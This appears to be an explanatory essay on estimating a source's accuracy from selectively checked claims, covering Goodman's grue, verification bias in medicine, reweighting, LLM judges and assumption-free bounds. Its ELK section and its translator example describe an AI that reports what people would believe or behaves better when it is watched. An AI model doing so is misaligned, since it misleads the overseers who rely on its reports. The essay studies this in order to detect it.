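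Every uncheckable claim, whatever its subject, belongs to the class of claims that its user can't check, so by definition the user has no checks in that class. Because the class has no statistics, a user following Reichenbach's rule turns to a broader one, where all the statistics come from claims that someone could check. The broader class is a sound substitute only if the obstacle to checking is unrelated to accuracy.

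More checks of the usual kind can make him more confident without making his estimate more accurate. Suppose he checks 150 claims about rarely used drugs instead of 20, all on drugs in the reference book, and still finds about 65% right. His standard error falls from 10.7 percentage points to 3.9. But if the model is right on only 40% of claims about combinations that no book covers, his estimate for the patient's drugs is still 25 points too high.

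## Goodman's riddle and the accuracy of a source

However many claims the pharmacist checks, his record will fit at least two descriptions of the model. The model may be usually right, or it may be usually right about the things people check and usually wrong about everything else. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones has a competitor of this kind, and philosophers still disagree about how to choose between them.

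### Grue

Every emerald anyone has examined has been green, which seems to support the conclusion that all emeralds are green. Goodman introduced the word "grue" to challenge this reasoning. Thorn and Schurz (2024) define an object as grue if and only if it is green and examined before a time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Let *t* be midnight tonight. Every emerald examined so far is then grue as well as green, so the same reasoning would support the conclusion that all emeralds are grue, which implies that any first examined tomorrow will be blue. No emerald has to change colour, since one still unexamined at midnight is grue if it has always been blue.

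A property is projectible if its observed instances support its holding in unobserved ones. Green seems projectible and grue doesn't, and Goodman's riddle is to explain why. The mention of a time in grue's definition doesn't explain it, because whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with. Goodman also defined "bleen", which means blue and examined before *t*, or green and not examined before *t*. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define green, as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen".

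The same trick works on a source's record. Call a claim show-right if it is right and someone has checked it, or wrong and nobody has. If people have checked 20 claims and found them all right, then all 20 are also show-right. The hypothesis that every claim is right predicts that the next unchecked claim is right, while the hypothesis that every claim is show-right predicts that it is wrong. This version is worse than Goodman's in one respect, because no check can tell the two hypotheses apart. Anyone can test Goodman's hypotheses by digging up an emerald tomorrow and seeing whether it is blue. But both hypotheses about the source predict that any claim someone checks will be right, so a right claim would fit both and a wrong one would refute both.

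### Equal likelihoods

Bayes' theorem makes the difficulty exact. For two hypotheses *A* and *B*,

P(*A* | record) / P(*B* | record) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(record | *A*) / P(record | *B*)].

The last factor compares the likelihoods, where each likelihood is the probability of the record under one hypothesis. Suppose a user starts with three hypotheses about a source, then checks ten claims and finds that all ten are correct.

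| Hypothesis | Probability before | Likelihood of ten right | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim is right | 90% | 1 | 98.9% |
| Every claim is show-right | 1% | 1 | 1.1% |
| Each claim has a 50% chance of being right | 9% | 1/1,024 | 0.01% |

The checks almost rule out the third hypothesis, and the probabilities of the other two rise in proportion. The odds between those two were 90 to 1 before the first check and would be the same after ten thousand. The user's probability that an unchecked claim is right rises from 94.5% to 98.9%, and further checks can't raise it noticeably.

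This can happen even if the source is imperfect. Suppose one hypothesis gives it an accuracy of *θ* on all claims, and another gives it *θ* on checked claims and a different accuracy *φ* on the rest. Under both, any particular pattern of *r* right claims out of *n* checked claims has the likelihood θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ, which doesn't depend on *φ*. If both also make it equally probable that people would check those particular claims, the user can separate them only by their prior probabilities or by information other than the verdicts, such as how the source produces its answers.

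### Entrenchment and natural kinds

Goodman's solution relies on the history of the words. People have used "green" in many predictions about unobserved things and have never used "grue" that way, so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses fit the evidence but conflict, he keeps the one whose terms are better entrenched. The rule depends entirely on past practice, so by this rule a community that had always made predictions with "grue" would be right to continue.

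Users have little past practice to go on when judging a new type of source. But Goodman allowed a new term to inherit entrenchment from a broader one. If each bag opened so far from a stack has held marbles of only one colour, one marble from a new bag in that stack is good evidence of the colour of the rest in that bag. A user could similarly treat an AI system as one more informant, and rely on his experience that people accurate about one subject are often accurate about related ones. This assumes that accuracy carries over between related subjects in AI systems as it does in people.

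Entrenchment also can't rule out competitors that use ordinary words. Teachers have long described pupils as good at routine questions and poor at hard ones, so that description is about as well entrenched as "reliable".

Quine (1969) took projectible terms to be those that apply to things of one kind, which raises the question of what a kind is. He pointed out that two things don't count as similar just because they belong to many of the same sets, since any two things do. Four objects, for example, can form 16 sets, and any two of the objects are both in exactly four of them. Counting shared properties instead of sets works only if "property" already means something that similar things share. Quine answered that people are born with a sense of similarity shaped by natural selection, and that science gradually corrects it.

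*Induction and Natural Kinds* makes the stronger claim that induction is justified because nature contains kinds whose members share essential properties. This suits emeralds, which have a common chemical composition. It is much less clear that a language model's answers form a kind, since the model may reproduce one answer from its training text and improvise the next. People's inborn sense of similarity may not help either. It developed when anyone who could talk fluently about medicine had probably studied it, and we can't assume that fluency is equally good evidence of knowledge in a machine trained to predict text.

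### Jackson's condition

In 1975 the philosopher Frank Jackson argued that observed cases support a conclusion about unobserved ones only if the observed cases would still have had the property if nobody had observed them. This is the simplest form of his condition, which he argued makes a list of projectible properties unnecessary.

An emerald that a jeweller examined this morning would still have been green if it had stayed underground. It would not have been grue, because an unexamined object is grue only if it is blue. So the jeweller can project green but not grue.

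Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, distinguishes several versions of this answer. Jackson's depends on what people know about how the observed cases would have turned out, Samir Okasha's only on what they believe, and Peter Godfrey-Smith's on what is true, whatever anyone believes. By Okasha's standard, a user who wrongly believes that a source behaves the same when nobody is watching can reasonably extend its record to unchecked claims, though he will get the wrong answer.

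#### A translator who knows when someone is checking

Suppose the exporter's translator works at a series of meetings, and a bilingual clerk attends half of them, chosen by coin toss. She checks everything he says and finds 95% of it right. But he prepares carefully only when he sees her in the room. If she had stayed away from those meetings, only 70% of his claims would have been right. The coin toss gave her a fair sample of meetings, but her presence made the translator more accurate at them. Many of the right claims therefore violate Jackson's condition, and the exporter shouldn't apply the 95% to meetings the clerk missed.

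The dependence on observation comes from the translator's behaviour here, whereas with emeralds it comes from the definition of grue. In an extreme case, show-right would be the better property to project. If the exporter knew that the translator was always right in front of the clerk and always wrong without her, he should expect every unchecked claim to be wrong. In a 1976 passage that Warren quotes, John Moreland made the general point about grue that either hypothesis might be the one to project, depending on the circumstances.

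The dependence can arise without any intention to deceive. If developers rewarded a language model for accuracy only on questions in a standard test format, it might learn to answer more accurately in that format than in others.

#### A translator who is right about easy sentences

Now suppose the clerk works secretly from recordings. She knows only everyday Japanese, so she checks the easy sentences and leaves the legal ones. She again finds that 95% of the translations she checks are right. Skipping a sentence would not have changed its translation, because the translator had already given it. Every right claim in her record therefore satisfies Jackson's condition, yet the translator could be wrong about most of the legal sentences.

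The condition misses this because it concerns only the checked claims. Let *a* be the accuracy on checked claims, *b* the accuracy those same claims would have had if nobody had checked them, and *c* the accuracy on the unchecked claims. Then

*a* − *c* = (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *c*).

The first bracket is the effect of checking on the source. The second is the difference between the claims people checked and those they didn't.

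| How the clerk checks | Checked claims (*a*) | Same claims, had nobody checked (*b*) | Unchecked claims (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the room, at meetings chosen by coin toss | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| From recordings, easy sentences only | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| In the room, easy sentences only | 95% | 85% | 60% |

If every claim that was right when checked would also have been right unchecked, the first bracket can't make the record look too good, but the second still can. The exporter needs both secret checks, which deal with the first problem, and random selection, which deals with the second.

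### Grue as a problem about gathering data

*Goodman's Problem and Scientific Methodology* (Godfrey-Smith, 2003) treats grue as a problem about how people gather data, and the second translator makes more sense on this approach. A diner who has seen only cooked lobsters shouldn't conclude that all lobsters are red, because cooking, not his looking at them, turned those lobsters red. Cooking is a confounder, a feature that explains the result in the sample and is missing from some of the cases outside it.

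In a developed form of Godfrey-Smith's test, an inference fails if the observed cases have the property because of a feature that all of them share and some unobserved cases lack. The feature can't just be a stronger or weaker restatement of the property. The feature is having been observed in the case of grue, and being easy in the case of the second translator.

Jackson's full condition can also handle the lobster case, because it applies to any feature the sample shares, including being cooked. But it blocks the inference only for someone who knows that cooking makes the difference. The inference fails Godfrey-Smith's test whether or not the diner knows why. The test is therefore more useful for explaining why an inference fails than for deciding whether to make one, since the exporter can't apply it until he has some idea of what the translator finds hard.

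Another of Goodman's invented words, "emerose," resembles the second translator even more closely. An emerose is an examined emerald or an unexamined rose. All examined emeroses have been green, and each would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but the unexamined ones are roses. In 1980 Jackson and Robert Pargetter added the requirement that the examined things would still have belonged to the class if nobody had examined them. This blocks the inference, because an unexamined emerald is not an emerose. Godfrey-Smith noticed that a class containing all emeralds plus the unexamined roses meets this requirement, since an examined emerald would have belonged to it anyway. "Sentences the translator has translated" is a class of this sort without any invented word, because it includes easy sentences that the clerk can check and legal ones that she can't.

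#### Too strict and too lenient

Taken literally, Godfrey-Smith's test is too strict. Crows are black because they have plenty of the pigment melanin, which albino crows lack. Under the test, someone who has seen thousands of black crows and no albinos would have had no good reason to expect the next one to be black. That seems wrong, because a careful person can make a good induction and still reach a false conclusion.

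Suppose a user draws 300 claims at random from a source's million, and the source is right on all of them because it understands the subjects. One in 10,000 of the source's claims concerns a subject it doesn't understand. There is a 97% chance that the sample contains none of those claims, and his inference would then fail the test even though he made no mistake in checking. A better test is whether his method could have reached the claims that lack the feature. A random draw could have reached them, but the clerk's method couldn't, because no legal sentence would ever have entered her record. This requirement is close to the positivity condition, and no method available to the user can meet it for uncheckable claims.

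The test may also permit too much. Israel Scheffler imagined a word defined by a list that names each examined emerald. The word applies to an object if it is on the list and green, or off the list and blue. An emerald on the list would still have been on it, and still green, if nobody had examined it, so the word satisfies the simple form of Jackson's condition. Robert Schwartz argued that Godfrey-Smith's test doesn't exclude the word either, since being on such a list explains nothing about an emerald's colour. This looks like a verbal trick for emeralds, but a model that has memorised the answers to 500 test questions is right because those questions are on a list, and in that case the test gives the correct result.

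#### The mirror-image reply

A defender of grue can turn Jackson's argument around by saying that an examined emerald would have been blue, and therefore grue, if nobody had examined it. Adina Roskies objected in 2008 that Jackson can't claim to know otherwise without begging the question. Warren replies that such a defender is disagreeing about physics, since the defender thinks an emerald's colour depends on whether anyone looks at it. People can reject that view because of everything else they know about light and minerals, without first deciding whether to project green.

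Christopher Dorst makes the objection more radical. Philosophers usually say that a statement about what would have happened is true if it holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours. Dorst argues that someone who thinks in terms of grue will count a world where the unexamined emerald is blue as more similar to ours. Warren answers that anyone who uses "similar" so strangely has changed the meaning of "would", so the two sides no longer disagree about anything.

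These replies are convincing for emeralds, but Warren's answer to Roskies is harder to apply to a source. Sensible people can disagree about whether a translator would have been as careful without the clerk, and there is no settled science to answer that factual question. With a new AI system, the user may know even less about what its answers depend on.

### Two ways to answer a question

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI case in which neither competing hypothesis is contrived. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a plan, which is a series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve plans whose predicted footage looks good. But the footage would still look good if a plan replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict that footage accurately, the predictor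 has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in place.

They don't know the right answers for plans that nobody understands, so they can't train the reporter on those. They train it on simple plans, where people can tell what happened, and hope it stays honest on complicated ones. Two quite different reporters would do well in this training.

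- The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the vault into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, this reporter finds the point where the diamond is and works out whether that lies inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes the actions and the predicted footage, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

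People's beliefs about the simple plans are true, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. When a plan involves tampering that no person could notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe. Mistakes in the training answers favor the human simulator. If people wrongly labelled 20 of 10,000 examples, the direct translator would lose marks on those 20, while a perfect human simulator would reproduce the mistakes and lose no marks.

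The human simulator satisfies the simple form of Jackson's condition. It doesn't behave differently when someone checks it, and its right answers in training would have been right even if nobody had checked them. But they were right because people could tell what had happened, and people can't tell what happened with the complicated plans. So it fails Godfrey-Smith's test for the same reason as the translator with the easy sentences.

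The example is hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities, and they accept that real systems would be messier. They want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method that has a plausible way to fail. The example doesn't show how often training would produce a human simulator. They also find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the honest reporter, because the predictor already has the information and translating it may be the most natural way to answer.

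The training answers can't show whether a reporter is honest, so researchers have tried to make the training method favour honesty, which amounts to changing the prior. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A direct translator's answers depend on details that people can't see, so they should vary more. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that works out the range of things a person might believe after seeing the footage, then picks one at random, using the internal state as its source of random numbers. Its answers vary as required but are no more honest.

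Others look for information beyond the answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) searches a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for patterns that track the truth even when the model's output is false. A small program called a probe makes these patterns readable. This is the right sort of evidence, since two reporters that give the same answers may compute them differently. But if researchers choose the probe by how well it matches answers people already know, it could be reading a pattern that tracks what people believe rather than the truth.

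### Arvan's argument

The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much more sweeping conclusion in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He summarises a 2024 paper which he says proves that making AI reliably follow human goals is "a fool's errand". He argues that whatever goals developers give a language model, they can never know whether it has learned a misaligned interpretation of them until after it misbehaves, and that safety tests can at best create an illusion that the problem is solved. The argument rests on underdetermination, because any finite set of tests fits many interpretations that lead to different behaviour in situations nobody has tested.

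The premise is true, but it is equally true of emeralds, bridges and bread. If it alone showed that tests provide no knowledge, nobody could know that the next loaf will be nourishing either. Norton, in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, notes that philosophers have long recognised that past patterns can continue in many ways. He argues that Goodman's stronger conclusion, that no account of induction can justify preferring one continuation over another, requires a perfect symmetry that occurs only in contrived circumstances.

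The number of competing interpretations also doesn't make them probable. A user could give the first one a probability of 0.5%, the second 0.25%, the third 0.125% and so on forever, and together they would add up to only 1%. To show that a good record is worthless, Arvan would need a reason to think the misaligned interpretations likely, beyond the fact that they fit the tests.

There may be such a reason for some interpretations. Nobody has a theory of why bread should stop being nourishing tomorrow, but developers do train language models partly on human judgements, and a model trained that way could plausibly learn to give the answers people would believe. A user can dismiss show-right as an invention, but needs evidence about the model's training or internal workings before dismissing the human simulator.

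## Correcting a biased record of checks

A user who suspects that the checked claims are unrepresentative can sometimes correct for this. The best remedy is to check new claims picked at random. If that isn't possible, the user can reweight the old checks, ask how atypical they would have to be to change the decision, or calculate bounds that hold no matter how the claims were chosen.

### A random audit

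To audit the source's 700 unchecked claims in the running example, the user lists them, has a computer pick 100 at random, and checks all 100. If 76 are right, he estimates that 76% of the 700 are right. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24/100), or 8.4 points, but it shrinks to just under 8 because he has checked a seventh of the 700. Adding the 278 right claims already in the record gives an estimate of 81% right for all 1,000 claims, give or take 5.5 points.

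The audit works whatever the earlier checkers were looking for, because the computer's choice is unrelated to whether a claim is right. The source also made its claims before the sample was picked, so it can't have taken extra care over the picked ones, as the translator did when he saw the clerk. The user has to check every claim the computer picks, because swapping a hard one for one he can settle quickly brings back the bias he was trying to remove.

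Cutting the margin to 4 points would take about 270 checks. He can save some effort by sampling the two kinds of claim separately and taking more of the hard ones, whose verdicts vary more. If he checks 27 routine claims and 73 hard ones, and weights the results by the 320 routine and 380 hard claims they represent, the margin is about 7 points for the same 100 checks.

### Reweighting the old checks

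If new checks are impossible, the user can make the old ones count for the claims people skipped. He works out each checked claim's chance *p* of being checked and counts the claim 1/*p* times. With *Y* = 1 for a right claim and *N* claims in total,

estimated accuracy = (1/*N*) × the sum of *Y*/*p* over the checked claims.

A correct claim has probability *p* of being checked and adds 1/*p* to the sum if it is, so on average it adds 1. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

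People checked 280 of the 600 routine claims, so each checked one counts as 600/280, or about 2.1 claims. They checked 20 of the 400 hard ones, so each of those counts as 20. The 266 routine claims found correct stand for 570, and the 12 hard claims found correct stand for 240. That makes 810 correct claims out of 1,000, or 81%, the same result as filling in the blank verdicts.

The corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 9 points, because 20 checks represent 400 claims. If one more hard claim had turned out wrong, the estimate would have dropped by two points. The 300 checks are about as informative as a random sample of 78 claims. The raw figure of 92.7% has a margin of only 3 points, which is misleading because it accounts for chance but not bias. A hierarchical model that uses data from other domains can steady an estimate based on so few checks, if the domains are similar enough.

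Reweighting assumes that verdicts are missing at random, meaning that among the hard claims, people chose which ones to check without regard to whether the claims were right. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes how this assumption fails when the people choosing use "soft information", such as interviews or free text, that never enters the data. A fact-checker's hunch is also soft information. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) argues that the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment. If he is right, we should be much less confident in the 81% than in the same figure from an audit.

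Some methods combine the weights with a model that predicts accuracy from the recorded features. They give the right answer in large samples if either the weights or the predictions are correct, a property called double robustness. This protects the user against a badly estimated chance of being checked, but not against the hunch, which makes both the weights and the predictions wrong.

### Medical tests and verification bias

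Doctors who evaluate a diagnostic test face the same problem. Each test result is a claim about whether a patient has a disease, and a biopsy or other definitive examination checks it. Doctors measure the test's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

Biopsies are unpleasant and costly, so doctors mostly give them to patients who test positive. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that this makes the test's sensitivity look too high, because few of the cases it missed are ever found, and its specificity look too low. This distortion is called partial verification bias.

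Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of 500 people screened for cancer with a scan.

| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan flagged 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It applies the disease rate among biopsied patients with a given test result to all patients with that result, then recalculates sensitivity and specificity. Two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which implies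 50 among all 400 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and specificity rises from 58% to 91%. The method is equivalent to reweighting the biopsied patients so that each one with a normal scan counts as ten.

#### A needle test for breast cancer

*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) applied the correction to a test in which a doctor draws cells from a breast lump with a fine needle and a specialist examines them. The data covered 1,820 tumours from a French cancer centre. Doctors had confirmed the diagnosis by examining tissue for 804 of the 842 tumours that tested positive, but for only 139 of the 771 that tested negative.

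The uncorrected sensitivity was 97%. Of the 139 negatives with a tissue diagnosis, 24 (about 17%) were cancers. The correction assumes the same rate holds for the other 632 negatives, which adds 109 missed cancers and lowers the sensitivity to 86%.

Other evidence in the study about those 632 tumours doesn't fit the correction well. Doctors followed 472 of them with imaging and found one cancer, whereas a rate of 17% implies about 80. Follow-up is a weaker check than tissue, but it would have had to miss nearly all of those cancers. More probably, doctors took tissue from the negatives that worried them for other reasons, so the tissue results were not missing at random given the needle test alone. A second correction that also used the patient's age, the tumour's size and the imaging results still gave 87%, so the doctors may have relied on something those variables don't capture. The true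 sensitivity could well be closer to 97% than to 86%.

Checking some results by tissue and others by follow-up creates a separate problem, differential verification bias. Pavlou and colleagues warn that using a better check for positive results than for negative ones can make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A user does something similar if he looks up an AI system's surprising answers in a textbook but checks the plausible ones by asking another model.

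#### Too few missed cases

The correction can also fail when its assumption holds. In the example of 500 patients, the corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the five cancers found among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans. It would be 77% if doctors had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none.

Cronin and Vickers tested this in a simulation of 5,000 patients, 500 of whom had the disease. They measured the test by the probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it, which they set at 0.75 (guessing would give 0.5). They hid 90% of the diagnoses, more often for patients with low scores, and applied the correction. When they did this five times to the same patients, the corrected figure ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. Over 2,000 repetitions the average was close to 0.75, so the method was nearly unbiased.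 However, a single corrected study of 5,000 patients was only about as precise as a fully checked study of 100, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

Published studies have the same weakness. One study of a self-administered swab test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but only 122 of its 435 women had the definitive examination, and none of them was a missed case. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%. Resampling the data to get an interval wouldn't have revealed this, since no resample can contain a missed case if the original has none. The corrected sensitivity in a heart study with 32 missed cases was much more stable. It was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 missed cases and 62% with 40.

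*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes a prostate cancer study that checked almost no one in its largest group. The study gave 403 men three screening tests and offered a biopsy to anyone with a positive result. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, one had a biopsy, because a computer program had spotted something on his scan. The correction therefore has to use one man, picked for an unusual reason, to represent all 221. Day and colleagues recommend that researchers biopsy a random share of the people who test negative. That would expose some healthy people to an unpleasant procedure, which is a serious objection in medicine but hardly applies to checking an AI system's answers.

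### Stretching an audit with a machine judge

Human checks are scarce, but a language model can mark thousands of answers cheaply. Its marks contain errors, and a user who simply reports the share it accepts will inherit them. Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, uses a small random sample of human checks to measure those errors and subtract them. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give a version that, for the 700 unchecked claims, works out as

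estimate = average mark over all 700 + average of (human verdict − mark) over the audited claims,

where marks and verdicts are 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

Suppose the judge accepts 574 of the 700 claims, or 82%. Among the 100 that people audited, it accepted 80, of which 74 were right, and rejected 20, of which 2 were right. So 76% of the audited claims were right, but the judge accepted 80%. Subtracting that 4-point excess from 82% gives an estimate of 78%. The margin is about 5 points, compared with 8 for the audit alone. Without the judge, the user would need about 190 human checks to get the same margin.

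The gain comes from replacing the variation in the verdicts with the smaller variation in the judge's mistakes. A judge that accepted 80% of claims at random would widen the margin to about 11 points. A common refinement multiplies the judge's marks by a number λ in both parts of the formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, and that a suitable λ keeps the judge from making the estimate less precise, since setting λ to zero ignores the judge. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that a large panel of judges can be worth only a few independent votes if they tend to make the same mistakes.

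The method still depends on how people choose which claims to check. If the user corrected the judge with the old record of 300 checks, he would mostly be measuring the judge's errors on routine claims. Song and colleagues showed this problem with house-price data, where they knew the true values. When they made expensive homes 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to enter the labelled sample, every method they tried gave biased results, including the one that ignored the predictions.

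The judge also mustn't be trained on the claims people later use to correct it, because it will look more accurate on those claims than on the rest. In another experiment with the same data, Song and colleagues trained the prediction model partly on the labelled homes. For three of the four quantities they estimated, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time.

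#### Which answers to check

A user who can check only some of the answers would like to check the ones the judge rates as doubtful. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on AI evaluation of this kind fixes the sampling scheme in advance, but some recent methods let earlier results guide later checks.

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) presents a method for checking answers that arrive one at a time. A cheap verifier scores each answer. The system accepts answers above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to an expensive checker that is always correct. If it checked only that middle group, it could keep accepting wrong answers indefinitely without detecting them. It therefore also checks a small random share of the answers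 it has accepted or rejected, and divides the results by the probability of a check. For example, if it checks accepted answers with a 5% probability and finds four wrong ones, it estimates that it has accepted about 80 wrong answers. The system also learns which of several cheap verifiers to use. In tests on reasoning problems, it was more accurate and cheaper than relying on any one of them.

A user may also stop checking as soon as the results look good, which makes ordinary intervals unreliable. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses a model's judgements to guide which items people audit, and produces intervals that stay valid no matter when the user stops.

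*Metric Match* (2026) is instead meant to estimate how closely a judge's scores track human scores. It uses other models' scores as stand-ins for human scores when choosing which texts people will annotate. This may make good use of a small annotation budget, but if those models make the same mistakes as the judge, the chosen texts could miss cases where people would disagree with the judge.

### How bad the unchecked claims would have to be

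A user who has only the old record and doesn't trust the assumption behind reweighting can run a sensitivity analysis to find how wrong the assumption would have to be to change his decision. Suppose he will rely on the 700 unchecked claims only if at least 70% of them, or 490, are right. Reweighting gives an estimate of 76%, or 532 claims. If he trusts the estimate that 304 of the unchecked routine claims are right, he needs at least 186 of the 380 unchecked hard claims, or 49%, to be right as well.

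The checked hard claims were 60% right, so his decision changes if the unchecked ones are more than 11 points worse. They would be if the checker was more than about 1.5 times as likely to pick a right hard claim as a wrong one, which could result from a mild preference for claims that are easy to confirm. Chance alone could also produce a gap that large, since the 60% comes from 20 checks and has a margin of error of about 21 points. Because either could have happened, he shouldn't rely on the claims.

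The conclusion would be much safer if he needed only half of them to be right. Just 12% of the unchecked hard claims would then have to be right, and the rate could be lower than that only if the checker had favoured right hard claims by a factor of almost nine. Whether the record is good enough therefore depends on the decision.

Some statistical models, including one that Kosinski and Barnhart published for medical tests in 2003, let the chance of a check depend on the verdict itself. These models replace the missing-at-random assumption with other assumptions. The record of 300 can't show which hard claims the checker favoured, so any answer from such a model comes from those other assumptions.

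#### Bounds without assumptions

The user can also assume nothing about the 700 unchecked claims. The source's accuracy on the full 1,000 then lies between 27.8%, if all 700 are wrong, and 97.8%, if all are right. Manski developed this approach in 1989 for outcomes that researchers observe for only some people. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes his example of estimating the chance that a homeless person will have a home six months later.

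The distance between the bounds always equals the share of unchecked claims, which is 70 percentage points here. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out the same result for separate groups. For the 400 hard claims, it gives bounds of 3% and 98%. For the 700 unchecked claims on their own, the bounds are 0% and 100%.

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether such wide bounds are any use. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similarly cautious analysis of surveys in 1954, but Cochran later decided that its figures for the possible error were too large to be useful. Manski sees the bounds as a starting point, to which a researcher adds assumptions one at a time. He calls the price of doing so the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make the conclusions less believable. Leaving chance error aside, the running example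 gives these results:

| What the user assumes | Accuracy on all 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.8% to 97.8% |
| People checked routine claims without regard to whether they were right | 58.2% to 96.2% |
| In addition, unchecked hard claims are no more accurate than checked ones | 58.2% to 81.0% |
| People checked both kinds without regard to whether they were right | 81.0% |

The third row may be the most useful for someone who thinks people checked the easier claims, because in that row the 81% is an upper bound rather than an estimate.

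Having several checkers can also narrow the bounds. Manski imagines three doctors whose records, taken separately, put their patients' chance of survival between 40% and 70%, between 20% and 60%, and between 50% and 100%. If the true chance is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must lie between 50% and 60%, the only range that fits every record. That is a strong assumption, because patients don't choose doctors at random. For claims, a user could make the assumption credible by assigning them at random to several checkers, even if each checker then skips whichever ones he likes.

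### Claims with no chance of a check

Reweighting needs positivity, the condition that every kind of claim had some chance of being checked. If people had checked none of the 400 hard claims, the weight for each checked hard claim would be 400/0, which is undefined, and there would be no such claims to apply it to. The Begg–Greenes correction fails in the same way if no patient with a negative test has a biopsy. Even a very small chance of being checked causes trouble, because the few claims that do get checked then carry very large weights.

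The condition still applies when a machine judge is used. The judge can grade the hard claims, but nobody can measure how often it gets them wrong without human verdicts on some of them. Its error rate on routine claims may be a poor guide, especially if hard claims are difficult for the judge and the source for the same reasons.

Bounds and sensitivity analysis still work. With only the 280 routine checks, the source's accuracy on all 1,000 claims lies between 26.6% and 98.6%. If the 95% rate holds for all the routine claims and a share *h* of the hard ones are right, the overall accuracy is 57% + 40% × *h*. A user who needs 80% overall must defend the assumption that at least 57.5% of the hard claims are right, and the record contains no evidence for it.

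A random audit can include individual claims that the user can't check. If he can't settle 12 of the 100 claims in his sample, he can only place the sample's accuracy within a 12-point range, and checking other claims won't narrow that range. Unsettled statements have the same effect in automated checks.

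## Waiting for predictions to come true or fail

A user who can't check a claim today can sometimes check it by waiting. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can judge an expert's record when he knows too little to tell whether the expert's answers are right. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone on the street in Santa Fe that day will know. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep turning out right, a novice can infer, without learning any astronomy, that she has some way of knowing that he lacks.

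A repair can be checked the same way as a prediction. The owner of a broken air conditioner doesn't know how to fix it, but he can see whether the engineer's remedy works. Success is unlikely to be luck when there are so many possible remedies, just as a doctor is unlikely to pick the right medicine from tens of thousands by chance.

Goldman admits that novices can seldom use this method directly. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to compile a witness's record. Goldman suggests that a few experts with verified records could lend credibility to the people they train or recommend, but this assumes that the pupils are about as good as their teachers.

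### Fixing the answer in advance

If a model makes a prediction before the event, it can't have seen the outcome in training, and a checker can't have picked the question because the answer was easy to look up. Both advantages depend on the user listing the questions in advance and scoring all of them. If the user drops the ones that prove tedious to settle, or lets the source publish only its successes, the scored predictions are again a selected sample.

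Suppose the exporter writes 50 questions about the next three months, covering exchange rates, tariffs and port strikes. He gives each one a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. He asks the model for the probability of each event, saves the replies with the date, and waits for every question to resolve. (A question's resolution is the event that shows whether a prediction was right.)

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong, so he needs a score. The usual one is the Brier score,

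(*f* − *x*)²,

where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

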